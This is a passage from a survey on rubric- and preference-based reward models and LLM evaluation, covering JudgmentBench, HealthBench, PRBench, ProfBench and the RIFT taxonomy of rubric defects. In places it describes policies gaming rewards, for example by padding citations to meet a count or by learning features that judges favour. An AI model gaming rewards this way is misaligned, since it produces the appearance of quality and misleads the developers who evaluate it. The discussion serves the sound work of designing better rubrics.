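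Some of this benefit may come from the timing of the rewards, since the fine-grained models scored individual sentences and clauses. In a separate experiment on toxic text, Wu and colleagues used the same automatic toxicity detector to score either the finished text or each sentence as the policy completed it. Toxicity fell to 0.081 with sentence scores and 0.130 with whole-text scores. Most current rubric rewards give one number to the whole response, so they lack this advantage.

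A larger set of ratings doesn't always help. At NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses, then fitted reward models to each. RewardBench tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses:

| Labels used for training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five ratings: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 92.4% |
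| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0% |
| Preferences | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness rating, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7% |

One rating did slightly better than five, but the five covered generic attributes, and a verbosity score may not help pick the better response. The differences are small, and the best result in the table came from combining ratings with preferences. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) makes a theoretical case for training on both together. A model trained to write a justification before choosing was 88.1% accurate, compared with 90.0% for a model trained to give only the choice.

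*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from another NVIDIA team, used labels much closer to rubric verdicts. The researchers started with paragraphs of human feedback on about 41,000 pairs of responses. A language model turned the feedback into yes-or-no judgments, such as "no" for code readability. The researchers kept only the judgments on which annotators agreed, about 100,000 out of 1.2 million. Reward models trained on these judgments could outperform preference models when matched for data. The feedback probably took more human effort than preference labels would have, since writing a paragraph takes longer than choosing a response.

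Other work measures how few examples a judge needs once it has explicit criteria. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derived reusable criteria from 1.5% of a preference dataset and found that the remaining data mostly repeated the same principles. In *CDRRM* (2026), a judge using generated rubrics stopped improving after about 3,000 training examples, even when the researchers increased the data to 20,000. These reductions are large, but they depend on language models that already contain a lot of knowledge about good answers. The checklist experiments, in which one judge chose better training pairs with a checklist than without, are limited as evidence in the same way, because neither condition used human labels.

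### The older case for comparison

Education researchers debated this question long before language models existed. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people are more reliable at comparing two things than at giving one thing an absolute value. Comparative judgment applies this idea to marking: teachers pick the better essay from each pair, and a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry turns their choices into a scale. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Pollitt among those who found comparative judgment a remedy for unreliable rubric marks on complex work. It cites Sadler for the deeper objection that rubrics confine markers to the listed qualities, so markers may miss things that experienced people recognize but can't easily list.

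Comparative judgment usually pools many choices, and pooling makes absolute marks more reliable as well. *SoK*, a survey of legal grading (Nagl, 2026), describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. Reliability was 0.58 for one professor's marks and 0.96 for the average of all 17. A fair test of the two methods therefore needs a similar number of judgments for each.

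### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues ran such a test on legal work. They took 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey's private collection, including revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting counterarguments to a summary judgment brief. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria and an average of 13. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three quality levels. Its instructions set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, all to excellent, all to good or all to intermediate.

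The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. On one task, a lawyer scored three documents, one from each level, with the rubric. On the next, the same lawyer compared three documents in pairs. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, and the researchers checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
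| Win rate of the higher-level document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per assessment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rubric time doesn't include the work of writing the rubrics, so the true difference in cost is larger.

The correlation of 0.908 overstates the reliability of a single comparison, because it pools about 17 preferences for each pair of levels on each task. If lawyers are right 67% of the time and err independently, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubrics much less. Their average scores put two levels in the right order on only 53% to 60% of tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yang and colleagues point out that rubric scores also become more stable as more people grade, but they converge on whatever the criteria measure. If the criteria miss the intended differences, more grading won't reveal them.

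When the researchers compared documents from different quality levels on one positive criterion, the two received equal points about three-quarters of the time. In an average rubric, that leaves about three criteria to separate them, and these favoured the worse document nearly as often as the better one. On a single criterion, an excellent document earned more points than a good one in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. The lawyers supplied about a dozen labels per document, but those labels carried very little information about which document was better. A method that picks the better document 54.2% of the time provides roughly 0.005 bits of that information per comparison, and one that is right 66.9% of the time provides about 0.08.

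All eight model graders also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Much of GPT-5.4's difficulty with rubrics came from how the points were combined. Between the intermediate and excellent levels, its average award for positive criteria rose from 9.4 to 10.3 points, but its average deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the better documents got lower totals. Without the deductions, its rubric scores put excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%, so its verdicts did contain information about quality that was lost in the total. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

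### Length and other doubts

The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so always choosing the longer document would have matched the intended order much more often than the lawyers did.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers had Claude rewrite only the weaker document in each of 300 comparisons, making it longer than the excellent one. They then asked 12 lawyers to repeat the comparisons. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

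If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length is half the drop, or 13.3 percentage points. Length would then account for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, leaving 7.0 points. This estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share of the advantage that remains. With length balanced, the excellent document would win about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the repeat covered only pairs with an excellent document, and rubric scores may also depend on length.

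Some of the effect of length is probably legitimate, since a memo that deals with more edge cases will be longer. But in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant features that model judges tend to favour, which flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. This is a serious risk for training, because a policy trained on the pairwise judgments would learn to produce those features.

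Other parts of the design may also have favoured comparisons. The instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, so lawyers never had to weigh a precise but incomplete memo against a thorough but careless one. A later test with mixed qualities found a similar gap, but only with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The researchers had also asked a model judge to compare pairs to check that the levels were distinguishable, and they report no similar check with rubrics. That judge preferred the excellent document to the good one only 69% of the time, so the intended order is an uncertain standard.

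The study also used only one set of rubrics, and Nagl objects that nobody had validated it against graded answers. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items related to the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. A rubric with more items on judgment and nuance might have done better. Finally, Yang and colleagues trained no models, so their results don't settle which labels would make a better reward. The ties are harder to dismiss, since length doesn't explain them and a policy can't learn from tied criteria.

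### Why one answer is better

Nagl's main objection to comparative judgment is that a preference ranks an answer without giving reasons or feedback, and that the rank can change when the other answers change. The changing rank is a problem for an exam board but much less so for GRPO, which uses only differences within a group of responses. The lack of reasons is a problem in both settings, because a student can't tell what to revise and a developer can't tell what the reward model has learned.

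A model can compare responses and still record reasons. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested this on human preferences between pieces of code. When a model scored each response separately on each criterion, it predicted the preferences with 47.5% to 50.3% accuracy, depending on how it combined the scores. An overall comparison without criteria reached 60.4%, and comparing the responses one criterion at a time reached 61.8%. Most of the improvement came from the comparison, but the criteria added a little accuracy and a record of where the responses differed. The benefit of comparison may not carry over to other fields. On four US law school exams that Nagl reviews, a model that compared answers using the professor's rubric did no better than one that used the rubric to grade each answer separately.

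### Using a rubric again

The claim that rubrics can be reused is the stronger of the two. A verifier can apply a rubric to a new response immediately, whereas a preference label can inform judgments of new responses only through a reward model, which adds its own errors. With ten criteria and 16 responses per prompt, one rubric yields 160 verdicts each time the prompt is used, with no further work from its author. Rubrics can also provide labels for data that would otherwise have none. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) applies rubric labels to every recorded run of an AI agent, including the many with no recorded outcome.

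The expert writes the criteria, but the verifier produces those 160 verdicts, with its own errors, so they don't count as 160 pieces of expert information. The right comparison is between the rubric and the preferences the same expert could have given in the hours spent writing it. The result depends on how often the prompt is used.

Reuse is also limited, because a prompt-specific rubric covers only its own prompt, while a reward model fitted to preferences will score a reply to any prompt, well or badly. A criterion missing from the rubric affects every response the verifier grades with it, whereas a mistaken preference label affects one pair, and other annotators' labels may outweigh it.

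Rubrics also carry less signal as the policy improves. If the policy learns to mention emergency services in 99% of its replies, every reply will pass that criterion in 92% of groups of eight, and the criterion won't distinguish between replies in those groups. The policy may also have developed new faults that no criterion covers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses this by comparing pairs of responses during training and turning the differences into new criteria. The resulting policies scored up to 8 percentage points higher on general benchmarks than policies trained only on human-written rubrics.

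## What do criterion-level grades show about where a model fails?

In training, a formula combines all the verdicts on one response into a single reward. To find out where a model fails, developers label each criterion with the quality it tests, such as accuracy or communication, and group the same verdicts by label. For each label, they add up the points the model earned across all the prompts and divide by the points available. The resulting scores make up a failure profile.

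Suppose two models answer the same few hundred medical questions, and the criteria carry 1,000 points in total (the figures are invented):

| Kind of quality | Points available | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | 200 | 190 (95%) | 120 (60%) |
| Accuracy | 400 | 280 (70%) | 260 (65%) |
| Asking for missing information | 200 | 60 (30%) | 140 (70%) |
| Communication | 200 | 170 (85%) | 180 (90%) |
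| Total | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |

A man with chest pain would be much safer with Model A, even though a leaderboard would rank the two models as equals. Their developers also have different problems to work on.

Developers can also label each prompt with a theme, such as emergency referrals. Every criterion for the chest-pain question would then count towards that theme, whatever quality it tests. *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, explains that scores by theme show where failures occur, while scores by kind of quality show how the answers fall short.

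### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has both sorts of label. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), and GPT-4.1 grades responses against them. The seven themes are emergency referrals, context seeking, global health, health-data tasks, responding under uncertainty, response depth, and communication suited to the user's expertise. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the emergency theme covers false alarms as well as missed emergencies because needless referrals burden the health system. Context seeking tests whether a model notices missing clinical details and asks for them.

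HealthBench's name for a kind of quality is an axis, and it has five: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, instruction following and communication quality.

Incomplete answers are a common weakness. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) reports that LLM-jp-3.1, a Japanese model, generally understood the translated conversations and gave relevant replies. But its completeness score was −0.223, meaning that deductions outweighed the points it earned. When a user with sickle cell anaemia asked about pain relief, the model correctly suggested common painkillers but didn't explain how to recognize a pain crisis. From a low overall score alone, a reader could have concluded that the model hadn't understood the question.

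Models also tend to neglect the patient's circumstances. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with similar axes, reports error rates of 48% to 65% on context awareness and 50% to 68% on completeness for six models, all of which did best on accuracy. The paper also sorts the errors of leading models by cause. Between 35% and 48% came from failing to account for the particular patient, for example by overlooking a second illness that rules out the usual drug. Hallucinations and gaps in medical knowledge each accounted for at most 8%, so more medical facts in the training data would probably have done little for these models.

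The small model MedPsy-4B, from November 2026, has a similar profile. It scored 74% on HealthBench overall, with 82% on emergency referrals but only 61% on health-data tasks. On the benchmark's hard subset, its weakest axes were context awareness and instruction following. These scores can be compared with one another but not with other published results, because the grader was not GPT-4.1.

HealthBench scores were also inconsistent across responses. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they fell by 33% when calculated from the worst of 16 responses instead of the average.

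A profile can still mislead if it counts every criterion equally. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study in which models met most of the low-stakes criteria on administration and communication, but frequently left out emergency escalation or warnings about dangerous treatments. The review concludes that such an omission should cap the whole score, so that a model can't make up for it with points for communication. The weights in the chest-pain rubric don't impose such a cap, so a reply that never mentions an ambulance can still earn 4 of the 9 positive points.

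By 2026, the original HealthBench had become less useful for comparing the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that combines medical benchmarks into an index, dropped it because it didn't separate eight test models well enough. The project kept OpenAI's newer HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on that test, Claude Opus 4.7 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 reached 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

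Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Most of their advice presumably wasn't bad, so some of the points they missed must be things a competent doctor leaves out. The scores also don't estimate everyday failure rates, because about a third of the cases came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

Newer models still share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses. In November 2026, the top ten models on the *InclusionMed* index all did better on patient communication than on clinical decision-making in HealthBench Professional. Their median scores were also lower for planning and carrying out treatment than for assessment and diagnosis. Gemini 4 Argon led the index with 49.1, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 48.9 each, but HealthBench Professional makes up only a fifth of the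 index.

### Law, finance, science and research reports

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test for law and finance. Its 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria in 11 categories came from 182 professionals. The top scores among 20 models were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, and 0.39 and 0.37 on the harder half of the tasks. Models were better at following instructions and giving practical advice than at getting the law or the figures right. They also did poorly on process transparency, which in finance means showing the formulas, steps and sources that another professional would need to check the answer.

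The researchers also looked below the level of categories. They identified the ability each criterion requires, grouped similar abilities into a tree, and compared models on each branch. On a branch covering corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. On a similar branch in finance, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34 and the best model scored 0.76. Such gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated, because searching many small groups of criteria for the largest differences also turns up some chance results.

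Splitting a rubric into categories can leave a category with only absence criteria. The usual penalty formula then fails because there are no positive points to divide by. This would happen to accuracy in the chest-pain rubric if its only accuracy criterion were the one that penalizes blaming indigestion. Akyürek and colleagues therefore score categories as R_credit does, counting faults avoided as points earned. A reply that avoids the mistake gets 3/3 and one that makes it gets 0/3. An empty reply would also score 100% for accuracy, so a high score in a category made up mostly of penalties may only mean that the model says little.

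*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) covers 80 report-writing tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, with an average of about 31 criteria each. Of these criteria, 63% test reasoning, 34% test extraction (finding the right facts) and 3% test style. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 65.9% overall. Its scores were similar for extraction (64%), reasoning (66%) and style (65%), but ranged from 49% in physics to 80% in consulting, so a breakdown by kind of criterion alone would not have shown its main weakness, physics.

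In the results, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 (without extended thinking) had nearly equal average scores, 53.4% and 53.5%. But Grok-4 scored 12 points lower in physics (33.6% against 45.8%) and about 6 points higher in both chemistry and consulting.

*ResearchRubrics* tests agents that search the web and write long reports, using 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria. The best of three commercial agents, Google's, met 67.7% of the weighted requirements when partly met criteria earned half credit. Sharma and colleagues found that two of the six categories of criteria, implicit requirements and synthesis, together accounted for 45% to 50% of failures. Implicit requirements are points that an informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a treatment. Synthesis means connecting sources instead of listing what each contains.

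These percentages are each category's share of the failed criteria on a prompt, averaged over the prompts where the category appears. Suppose a report fails 4 of 10 implicit criteria and both of its 2 criteria on references. Implicit requirements then account for 67% of the failures, although the agent met most of them and met neither of the criteria on references. Implicit requirements are one of the two largest categories in *ResearchRubrics*, so their share of failures partly reflects how many criteria the experts wrote.

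Splitting the failures by importance is more useful. Most failures on implicit requirements involved optional criteria, while failures on synthesis and explicit requests came mainly from mandatory ones. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or a sound report that lacks polish. They attribute the failures to the agents' architecture because all three agents showed the same pattern. But all three were also graded on the same criteria, so the rubrics could have produced that pattern.

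### From a profile to a fix

Developers can use a model's weak categories to decide what data to collect. The developer of Model A could commission conversations in which users leave out their age or medication, with rubrics that reward the model for asking about them. Developers can also turn failures into criteria. Chen and colleagues call rubrics derived from past failures "error-inductive".

Raising the weight of the failing criteria takes less work than supplying examples of the missing behaviour, and it improved the policy in the *CompoWorld* experiment, but it works only if the policy sometimes meets those criteria. If the policy meets a criterion 1% of the time, all eight responses in a GRPO group will usually fail it, and when they do, a larger weight has no effect. The policy then needs the examples.

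Before collecting data, it helps to check what causes a weakness. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3 on *ProfBench* with and without the source documents that experts had chosen for each task:

| What o3 could use | Extraction | Reasoning | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own knowledge | 43.3% | 54.8% | 63.1% | 52.0% |
| Web search | 51.1% | 57.9% | 60.8% | 56.1% |
| The experts' documents | 60.4% | 61.8% | 63.0% | 61.4% |

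The documents raised the extraction score by 17 points and the reasoning score by 7, but did not change the style score. For a model in the first row, better retrieval looks more promising than further training in reasoning. Web search recovered less than half of the lost extraction score, so finding the right documents was a weak point.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the full cycle from finding a model's failures to releasing a new version. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses, noting where a model missed context, sounded too confident or should have urged the user to seek care. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and measures each model against them. A panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and found that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, missed fewer warning signs than older models, asked for missing context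 more reliably and adapted better to local healthcare. It also did better on these points than doctors writing their own answers. On live traffic, the share of health responses that automatic monitors flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months.

These are the improvements a profile is meant to produce, but it's unclear how much the profile contributed. OpenAI also credits general advances in the model, and it published no comparison with a version trained without the physicians' feedback.

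Profiles can also show where a new version of a model has become worse. If Model B in the invented table replaced Model A, the overall score would stay the same, but the score on emergencies would fall by 35 points. Changes that seem harmless can cause such losses. When Akyürek and colleagues turned on web search, o3's score on hard legal tasks rose from 0.352 to 0.398, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on hard finance tasks fell from 0.266 to 0.207. The researchers attribute the losses mainly to models relying on sources instead of giving a coherent answer.

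A difference in category scores is more likely to be due to chance when the category has few criteria. GPT-5's style score on *ProfBench* had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across 16 runs, compared with 1.1 for reasoning, because the 40 tasks used contain only about 37 style criteria. If two versions of a model varied that much and each ran once, their style scores would have to differ by about 21 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 16 runs each, a difference of about 5 points would be enough.

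The grader also has to stay the same from one model version to the next. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, differences in judges' severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in essay scores, so a developer who upgraded the grader and the model together couldn't tell which one had changed the model's profile of grades.

### What a profile can hide

A profile of criterion-level grades is informative only if the grader judges each criterion separately. The halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, can prevent this. For example, a grader might credit a fluent, well-organized reply for asking about medication when the reply only mentioned it in passing.

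This makes a model's performance look more even across areas than it is. If a grader is impressed by how well Model A handles emergencies and wrongly passes half of the missing-information criteria that the model failed, its score for missing information rises from 30% to 65%. Its worst weakness then looks only slightly more serious than its problems with accuracy, where it scored 70%.

The size of the effect depends on the grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured how strongly 12 model judges' scores for different essay traits correlated beyond what real differences between the essays explained. This unexplained correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, depending on the judge. Those judges gave graded scores for broad traits, and a general impression may have less influence on yes-or-no verdicts about specific facts.

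The usual precaution is to send the grader one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main experiments, citing earlier work on halo effects. This keeps one verdict from influencing the next, but the grader still reads the whole response and can form an impression of it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a direct test in which a model rates one attribute of something, with and without praise or criticism of an unrelated attribute. A developer could adapt this by polishing the prose of a reply without changing its medical content, then checking whether the verdicts on content change.

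Overlapping criteria also distort a profile by making one fault look like several. If Model A doesn't ask which drugs the patient takes, it may lose points for context and then for completeness, because without that information it can't warn about a drug interaction. A developer who treated the two low scores as separate problems might pay to fix both. The *ProfBench* experiment probably includes some of this overlap. Removing the documents didn't change o3's ability to reason, but its reasoning score fell by 7 points, presumably because it had fewer facts to reason from.

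Criterion-level grades don't show failures that no criterion covers. A reply to the chest-pain question could include a made-up, dangerous dose of aspirin and lose no points, because the rubric has no line about doses. Whole areas can be missing too. *ClinConsensus* notes that HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China, so a model could ignore them without changing its profile. The experts behind *ResearchRubrics* had strong technical backgrounds but were not specialists in the subject of each prompt, so they may have missed errors that a specialist would notice.

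Grading more responses with the same rubrics cannot uncover these failures. Someone has to read responses without a checklist, as OpenAI's physicians do when they describe new ways a response goes wrong. Monitoring live traffic also helps, because it can flag a false statement on a subject that no rubric mentions. However, OpenAI's published figure covers only factual errors, so it would not include cases where the model failed to ask a question it should have asked.

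## What makes a rubric good, and how is it tested?

Experts can often sense that an answer is bad before they can say why. A doctor reading a reply about chest pain might feel uneasy and only then notice that it tells the patient to drive himself to hospital. A rubric writer has to foresee such mistakes and describe them plainly enough that a verifier with no clinical experience can detect them. This is hard even for simple tasks, because people work out some of their standards only when they start grading.

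### Criteria change as people grade

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products on language models write checks for GPT-3.5's output on a simple task. The model had extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, turns them into automatic checks and selects the checks that best match the user's own grades.

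Eight of the nine participants thought the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. Once they began grading, though, five wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entities were. People need criteria to grade outputs but discover what their criteria are through grading, which the researchers call criteria drift.

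People can also mean different things by the same criterion. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the model to skip anything tagged, so "#Nike" should produce no entry, while another wanted an entry for Nike without the symbol. Both got the same check, a search for the hash character, which was right for only one of them.

An obvious remedy is to read some responses before writing the rubric. Only two participants graded first, and both found it very useful. A third, who hadn't, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples. But the study had no outside standard of quality, so it can't show that the later criteria were better. Participants who relaxed "all" to "most" might have reached a more sensible view of the task, or they might have grown used to the model's mistakes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports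 similar revisions and raises the same doubt. It also warns that a model that sees responses before writing criteria may anchor on flawed responses. A reasonable compromise is to draft the rubric from the prompt, revise it against responses from several different models, and then test it on responses not used in the revision.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defects of finished rubrics into eight kinds. The table illustrates them with invented criteria for the chest-pain question.

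| Defect | Faulty version | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "Responds with appropriate urgency" | "Tells the user to call emergency services before discussing causes" |
| Non-atomic | One 9-point item: says to call, explains the sign and advises rest | Three items worth 5, 3 and 1 points |
| Ungrounded | "Any aspirin dose is correct" | "Any aspirin dose matches the attached guideline" |
| Misaligned or rigid | "Tells the user to call 911" | "Tells the user to call the local emergency number" |
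| Missing criteria | Nothing about travel to hospital | A penalty for telling the father to drive himself |
| Hackable | "Lists at least ten symptoms of a heart attack" | "Explains why these two symptoms together are a warning sign" |
| Low signal | Most points for being polite and on topic | Most points for the call to emergency services |
| Redundant | "Says to call an ambulance" and "Urges the user to get an ambulance" | Only one of the two |

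Subjective, non-atomic or ungrounded criteria make verdicts unreliable because two careful graders can disagree. If criteria are misaligned, rigid or missing, the rubric measures the wrong thing, even when graders apply it consistently. If a rubric is hackable, low-signal or redundant, its total score can be a poor guide to quality even when each item looks sensible.

Qi and colleagues give a decision rule for each defect. To check for low signal, the annotator imagines three to five responses ranging from weak to excellent and asks whether their total scores would differ much. To check for redundancy, the annotator removes a criterion and asks whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. "The code compiles" and "the code passes its tests" are both worth keeping, because code can compile and still fail its tests.

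Fixing one defect in a criterion can introduce another. *Autorubric*, which describes an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, recommends wording criteria as observable behaviour. For example, it replaces a requirement for excellent research with one for at least three peer-reviewed sources. The new criterion is much less subjective, but a policy could satisfy it by citing three irrelevant papers, and a response with two excellent sources would fail. Qi and colleagues accept minimum counts only when another requirement makes padding useless, such as one that every citation support a specific claim.

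### How reliably people and models find the defects

The researchers, most of them at the data company Snorkel AI, derived their categories from existing rubrics. Three experts annotated each of 85 rubrics from five collections covering general instructions, code, creative writing and research reports. Experts wrote the rubrics in two of the collections, and models generated those in the other three. The annotators began with free-form criticisms, which GPT-5.2 used to propose a first list of defects. Over four rounds, the annotators applied the list, noted what it failed to cover and revised it, until nobody had anything to add.

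In a final check, pairs of experts agreed on about 87% of the labels. Raw agreement can flatter graders, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two graders who each pass 90% of responses at random will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

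The table shows the experts' kappa for each defect and how well GPT-5.2 matched expert labels on 50 rubrics. F1 is high only if the model finds most of the real defects and raises few false alarms. The last column shows the F1 that a program would get by flagging every rubric, estimated from how common each defect was.

| Defect | Kappa between experts | F1 of GPT-5.2 | F1 from flagging everything |
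|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Non-atomic | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Hackable | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Low signal | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Redundant | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

GPT-5.2's highest score, for finding subjective criteria, is its least informative, because nearly three-quarters of the rubrics had such criteria and flagging every rubric would have scored almost as well. The model was more useful for finding misaligned, redundant and low-signal rubrics. It found none of the hackable ones, though there were probably only about four. The experts' figures are also uncertain, because their agreement rates take only three values (80%, 86.7% and 93.3%), as one would expect from a check on about ten rubrics.

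Expert-written rubrics were more often misaligned or rigid than model-written ones (63% vs. 20%), but less often subjective (53% vs. 87%). The two groups came from different collections, so differences between their tasks may explain some of this.

Rubrics with more defects were somewhat more likely to lead a model judge away from human preferences, but the correlation was only 0.16. The number of defects is therefore a weak predictor of how well a rubric works, perhaps because one missing criterion can matter more than five vague ones.

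In a later version of the work, the researchers deliberately corrupted about half of the criteria in 60 rubrics for each kind of defect. Model ratings of content validity fell sharply for hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria, and a panel of three other models confirmed the drop. But bundled criteria were rated more relevant than the separate originals, and ungrounded criteria barely changed the ratings. A reviewer who asks only whether each criterion is relevant would probably miss both of these defects.

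### An audit of medical benchmarks

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, September 2026) applied RIFT to three medical benchmarks. It covered all 1,135 physician-written criteria in HealthBench Professional, all 5,262 expert-written criteria in MentalHealthBench (a set of mental-health conversations in eleven languages), and 500 of LiveMedBench's 2,756 cases. Models did all the flagging of defects. On HealthBench Professional, five models each judged every criterion, so the paper could also report the defects on which a majority agreed.

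| Defect | HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 | HealthBench Professional, majority of five | MentalHealthBench, GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% | 43.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| Non-atomic | 29.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| Missing criteria (share of conversations) | 97.7% | 89.1% | 64.0% |

The individual judges differed far more than the table shows. Depending on the judge, the share of HealthBench Professional conversations with a low-signal rubric ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%, and the share with a hackable rubric from 1.6% to 41.9%. Judges also disagreed about which items were at fault, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 for each defect. The same models agreed well when they graded responses, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. Deciding whether a response meets a criterion seems much easier than deciding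 whether the criterion is good.

No clinician checked the flags, and some are probably wrong. RIFT counts a criterion as rigid if it demands something the prompt neither asks for nor reasonably implies. A general-purpose model may apply that label to a warning any doctor would consider necessary. HealthBench Professional has a high rate of missing criteria because, with only about two criteria per conversation, nearly every rubric leaves something out. MentalHealthBench has about four per conversation and a lower rate. An omission does harm only when responses differ on the missing point.

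### What bundling does to scores

Dixit and Hosseini tested how one defect, bundling several requirements into a single criterion, affects scores. They split each bundled criterion into separate ones, divided its points equally among them, and had the same model regrade the same responses.

Suppose a 6-point criterion that lists three things is split into three 2-point criteria. If the original required all three, a reply that does two of them earns 0 points before the split and 4 after. If it required at least one, a reply that does only one earns 6 before and 2 after. Splitting should therefore raise scores for "all of" criteria and lower them for "at least one of" criteria. The directions reverse for penalties. A grader that had become stricter or more lenient would shift scores for both kinds in the same direction.

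The results on HealthBench Professional matched these predictions. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the responses and the grader. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points. In 52 of 219 "at least one of" criteria, the response had met exactly one of the options and received full credit.

The effects on whole benchmarks were much smaller. Splitting every bundle lowered six models' scores on HealthBench Professional by 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking. Scores on MentalHealthBench mostly rose slightly, as expected, because 53% of its "at least one of" bundles are penalties, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. On LiveMedBench, scores changed by less than one point.

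A rubric that produces a stable ranking of models may still give a poor training signal. The ranking averages scores over about 500 conversations, while GRPO compares responses to a single prompt. Under the "at least one of" criterion, a reply that does one of three things earns the same 6 points as a reply that does all three, so training on this criterion doesn't favor the fuller reply.

Splitting a criterion doesn't always improve it. A physician who writes "recommends at least one of these three antibiotics" presumably doesn't want a response to recommend all three. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that although their experiment shows the scoring rule matters, clinicians would have to judge which version better reflects quality.

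### How many criteria, and on what scale?

Which criteria a rubric keeps probably matters more than how many. Gunjal and colleagues trained a worse policy when they cut their rubrics down to the essential criteria, but Yazdani and colleagues nearly matched ordinary GRPO using only the most informative half of theirs.

A test by Shankar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared checks built with a user's help in EvalGen with checks that SPADE selected automatically. On one task, EvalGen's three checks performed the same as SPADE's five. On another, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, compared with 49% for SPADE's nine, and both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs.

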